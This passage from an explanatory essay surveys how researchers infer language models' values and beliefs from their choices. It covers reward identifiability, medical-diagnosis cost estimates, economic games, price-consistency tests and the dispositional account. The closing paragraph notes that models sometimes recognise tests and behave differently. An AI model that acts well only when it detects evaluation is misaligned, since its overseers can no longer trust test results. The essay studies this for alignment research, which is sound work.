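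In their poker example, different combinations of beliefs and motives can explain the same action. Alice has a full house and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want his money and believe her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confident play that he has the better hand. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand is weaker would help, since she would call if she wanted money and fold if she wanted him to win. But this inference again assumes that she is competent at getting what she wants.

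If Alice were a program, someone could read her code. One version might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half, while another might estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. The code would show which version she is, as long as its variables mean what their names suggest. Researchers who can study an AI only through its inputs and outputs can't do this.

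### When several reward functions fit

Even an AI that never makes mistakes can leave its reward function uncertain. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied how much uncertainty remains with unlimited data, and when it matters. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) the answer to the question that the researchers are asking. The uncertainty is harmless if

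f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In other words, any two reward functions that produce the same data must also give the same answer.

Suppose an AI moves medical plans from draft to review to approval, and each reward loses 10% of its value for every step of delay. Plans cannot skip review. An "approval" reward function gives 10 points when a plan is approved and nothing otherwise. A "review" reward function gives 9 points when a plan enters review and nothing when it is approved, but subtracts 10 points if the plan returns to draft and 1 point for each step it waits in review.

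Both functions give 9 points to a plan that goes straight through and 8.1 to one that waits a step in review. The totals for a new draft match for every possible route, so the same policy is best under both. This is an example of potential shaping, a change to the rewards that never alters which policies are best, even if the environment changes. The two functions are interchangeable for predicting what the AI will do, but they suggest different answers about whether it values review for its own sake, and nothing the AI does can show which answer is right.

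Other differences between reward functions disappear only in a particular environment. Suppose a treatment cures half of patients. Scoring a cure at 20 and a failure at 0 gives this treatment an expected reward of 10, the same as scoring both at 10. If a better drug raises the cure rate to 90%, the expected reward rises to 18 under the first scoring but stays at 10 under the second. Skalse and colleagues also note that the reward for something that cannot happen could be anything. If an AI has never had access to patients' private records, its choices are compatible with any value it might place on reading them.

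Observing the AI in several environments can reduce this uncertainty, but it cannot rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate descriptions, because those fit the AI's choices in every environment.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

Researchers can draw conclusions about values if they are willing to add assumptions about the AI.

| Assumption | What it rules out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
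| The AI acts on the probabilities it reports or receives | A high weight on harm that is really a high estimate of its probability | The AI distrusts the stated number or acts on a different one |
| The AI usually picks what it values more, and its errors follow a specified pattern | Reversed or empty values | An error outside the pattern looks like a value |
| The AI's values are the same in every setting studied | Reward functions that fit in one setting and fail in another | The AI's priorities change with the task |

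They also have to fix the scale of the values by convention, as with the weights in a logistic regression. Several 2026 studies rely on these assumptions, and their results give some idea of how well the assumptions hold for language models.

### Measuring beliefs separately

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate language models' beliefs from their preferences in medical diagnosis. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on cases of childhood fever, infant crying, and possible heart disease or diabetes. For each case, they asked for the probability that the patient had the condition in question and, in a separate conversation, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then estimated how much weight each model seemed to put on avoiding a false positive,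 a false negative and a deferral.

If we ignore deferral, a model should be indifferent between diagnosing an illness and ruling it out when

p × (cost of a false negative) = (1 − p) × (cost of a false positive)

where p is the probability of illness. If a model switches from ruling out to diagnosing at a reported probability of 20%, it seems to consider a missed illness four times as costly as a false alarm. But if it reports 20% while acting as though the probability were 50%, it considers the two errors equally costly.

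The estimates therefore depend on whether a model uses the probability it reports. Yamin and colleagues added random noise that changed the reported probabilities by about 10% on average, and the typical cost ratios moved by no more than 2.5%. Averaging five reports and asking for the probability in a prompt that specified the costs also made little difference. These checks are useful, but a model that consistently understated its probabilities could pass all of them.

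Combined with the reported probabilities, the fitted costs accounted for 61% to 82% of each model's decisions. When Yamin and colleagues instead used the costs that the models said they would apply, they could account for 24% to 60%. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the fitted costs to explain those same decisions. Some models also deferred in almost every case in some tasks. A near-zero cost of deferral predicts this well, but those decisions contain little information about how the model weighs false positives against false negatives.

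When a model's own probability estimate was added to the prompt, the fitted costs accounted for 85% to 100% of decisions, but the costs themselves changed. The models deferred less, as if they now assigned deferral a higher cost. If they had already been combining that estimate with stable costs, repeating it should have made little difference. Either they had not been using the estimate, or seeing it changed how they weighed the outcomes. Both possibilities make it harder to interpret the original costs as values.

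Giving the models correct probabilities caused a similar problem. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much this would improve each model's decisions if its costs stayed the same. Their predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. The correlation rose to 0.75 when they re-estimated the costs from the new decisions, though this is partly circular because the same decisions determine the actual improvements. The prompt was supposed to change only the models' beliefs, but it seems to have changed their apparent preferences too.

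### Estimating preferences and errors together

Errors are harder to isolate when a decision has later consequences. Suppose an AI and a partner play a game in which every token the AI contributes to a common project returns 0.4 tokens to the AI and 0.8 to the partner. The AI loses a net 0.6 tokens for each one it contributes, but if the partner copies the AI's last move, the AI gets 0.8 tokens back in the next round. A selfish AI that plans ahead will therefore contribute, and so will a short-sighted AI that cares equally about both players. Their choices differ only in the last round, when the selfish AI has nothing to gain by contributing.

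*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* studied three models in games of this kind: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. One game involved contributing to a public good, another preventing a shared loss, and a third managing a resource that the players could exhaust. The researchers told the models how the partner would play, which removed one source of uncertainty about the models' beliefs. Apart from a constant, they assumed the utility function

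U = θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y| + θᵥE

where X is the AI's payoff, Y is the partner's and E is the environmental outcome. The parameter θₐ is altruism, the partner's share of the weight on payoffs. The weights θₘ, θₑ and θᵥ measure concern for payoffs, equality and the environment, and their absolute values must add up to 1, which fixes the scale.

The researchers estimated these values together with five kinds of departure from ideal play: discounting future rounds, considering only the current round, choosing inconsistently, repeating earlier moves and occasionally choosing at random. They assumed that the AI plans well and usually picks the best option, and relaxed this assumption only as far as its choices required. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It is reasonable, but it makes the estimated values depend partly on what the researchers counted as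 an error.

Allowing for both unexpected values and errors improved predictions of held-out choices. The researchers also compared the estimates with priorities they had given the models in 23 written personas. The two correlated at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game, which is good evidence that the method can recover broad priorities. Individual estimates were less reliable. For a persona that cared only about the environment, the average estimated environmental weight was 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss and 0.88 in the public goods game, but 0.42 in the resource game. In the resource game, the models may have followed the instruction less closely, misjudged how their choices would affect the resource, or made errors that the method doesn't account for.

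Without a persona, all three models weighted the partner's payoff about as much as their own when they answered 15 questionnaire-style tasks, but gave it almost no weight in the games. Poor planning cannot fully explain the difference, because in the final round of every game, when there was nothing left to plan, the models still earned more for themselves than their questionnaire answers predicted. However, estimates from one game usually predicted the chosen action in the others at least as well as a benchmark that knew the persona's priorities and assumed ideal play. The models therefore had fairly stable priorities within this family of games, but the questionnaires did not measure them. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from errors.

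### Whether one utility function fits

All these methods assume that an AI's answers come from a single utility function. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this assumption by asking for the same information in different ways. They described a traveller or tenant to a language model and asked how much that person would pay for particular flights, apartments or hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as attractive as another.

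Suppose a model judges that the traveller would pay up to $400 for flight X and $500 for flight Y, and the actual prices are $300 and $350. X is worth $100 more than its price and Y $150 more, so the two would be equally attractive if Y's price rose by $50. If the model answers $20 when asked directly how large that rise would be, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers.

Ford and colleagues put 300 questions to each of six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, and asked each question 15 times. They divided the questions into nine groups, each with its own product type and customer description. For five of the models, no utility function could reproduce the average answers in any group. For Qwen 3.6 27B, the test ruled out such a function in only four groups, but it may have missed inconsistency in the others because Qwen's answers varied too much from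 one run to the next. Qwen's typical error for hotels was 45% of the average price, the largest of any model's, so the lower count doesn't show that it was the most consistent.

The typical error of the best-fitting utility function was between 2% and 6% of the average price for flights and apartments, and between 19% and 45% for hotels. The two ways of asking produced clear preferences for opposite offers in 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model.

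A model can rank outcomes consistently but be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. If it judges B to be $10 better than A, C to be $10 better than B, and C to be $5 better than A, its ranking of C, B and A is consistent, but the first two judgments imply that C is $20 better than A. Ford and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with the orderly rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found when they asked models only which outcome they preferred.

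These judgements were about what a described customer would pay, so they are not direct evidence about the models' own values. The test also assumes that a dollar is always worth the same, which would not be true for someone with a strict budget. Nobody asked people the same questions, and people are often inconsistent about prices too.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

We might expect an AI to work harder for outcomes it values. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment with promised consequences, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, but work done for a high-ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one only 51.2% of the time.

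A few models could have responded to the promised outcome without it showing in the average, so Zhou and Ackerman checked all 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Promising a better outcome did not reliably improve the work in any combination, whereas simply urging the model to do well did in 25. Urging also made the incident reports about 66 words longer on average, compared with 2 words for the better outcome.

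Neither a larger gap between the two outcomes' utilities nor letting the models reason before writing led to better essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not produce better essays than a competition with no stated consequence. The 95% confidence interval for the overall result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, which is consistent with a small effect but not with one close to the exhortation's 76.8%.

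Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. This is true of preferences that affect only answers to hypothetical questions, but values can influence behaviour in ways other than effort. An AI that ranks some nationalities' lives above others might write no better for the people it favours, yet still favour them when allocating medical aid. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026), which found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most advanced models available, because of the cost.

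### Priorities when the stakes rise

In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep the same priorities as a situation gets worse. They generated 3,302 moral dilemmas, each with five increasingly serious steps, and gave them to nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. At each step, a model chose between two actions that represented different values, and it could see its earlier choices.

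Care was the most stable value. At every step, all the models chose it in about 63% to 74% of the cases where it was an option. Some models chose fairness more often in later steps. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it 53% of the time at the first step and 68% at the last. Wu and colleagues state that no model reversed the direction of a preference, but they also report that Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of choosing sanctity fell from 52% to 42%.

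These shifts could occur even if the models' values stayed the same, because a model can choose a value more often when later steps pair it with values the model ranks lower. If the first step mostly pairs fairness with care and the last mostly pairs it with loyalty, a model with fixed priorities could choose fairness more often at the end. To test for a real change, researchers would have to compare the same pair of values at every step and keep the rest of the story as constant as possible.

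### The dispositional account

A dispositional account identifies an AI's values with its dispositions, whereas the discussion so far has treated values as something behind an AI's choices that researchers must infer. Freedman and Toni draw on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, for whom belief depends on stable patterns in behaviour and related dispositions, not on what a system is made of. On a similar account of values, valuing safety would consist in reliably choosing safer options, objecting to dangerous ones, changing a plan on learning that it is unsafe, and so on.

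This is a good answer to Armstrong and Mindermann's strangest cases. If an AI does all these things in every situation, it is hard to see what could make it true that the AI really values danger and keeps making mistakes. A dispositionalist can say that the AI values safety, and that the alternative is a misleading description of the same pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann could reply that this is a normative assumption, but many people would accept it, and it does not require access to the AI's inner workings.

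Beliefs still matter on this account. The AIs with harm weights of 50 and 10 refuse the same requests, but they respond differently when someone tells them the probability of harm. That difference is part of their dispositions, and a record of refusals leaves it out.

For the same reason, a dispositionalist cannot infer a value from one kind of choice. Suppose the hospital's AI reliably picks the safer plan when it sees two columns of ratings, but leaves out routine safety checks when it writes a plan itself, and approves a dangerous plan if a manager is in a hurry. It has a stable disposition to prefer higher safety ratings in a table, but it would be wrong to say that it values safety. Discovering the difference takes the same varied tests that a believer in hidden values would want.

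Freedman and Toni therefore claim only a weak, local form of "superficial belief". They also cite Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), who argue that a single statement is not enough to attribute a belief to a model, and that its states must meet standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Uniformity and use seem as important for values as for beliefs. The gap between questionnaires and games is evidence against uniformity, and Zhou and Ackerman's results are evidence that models do not always put their preferences to use.

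People who value honesty sometimes lie, so a value doesn't have to guide every action. A dispositionalist can treat valuing as a matter of degree and specify the situations in which the pattern holds. That specification should include whether anyone is watching, because there is evidence that language models sometimes recognise when they are being tested and behave differently as a result. If an AI protects patients' privacy only when it recognises a test, even perfectly consistent test results do not show that it values privacy.
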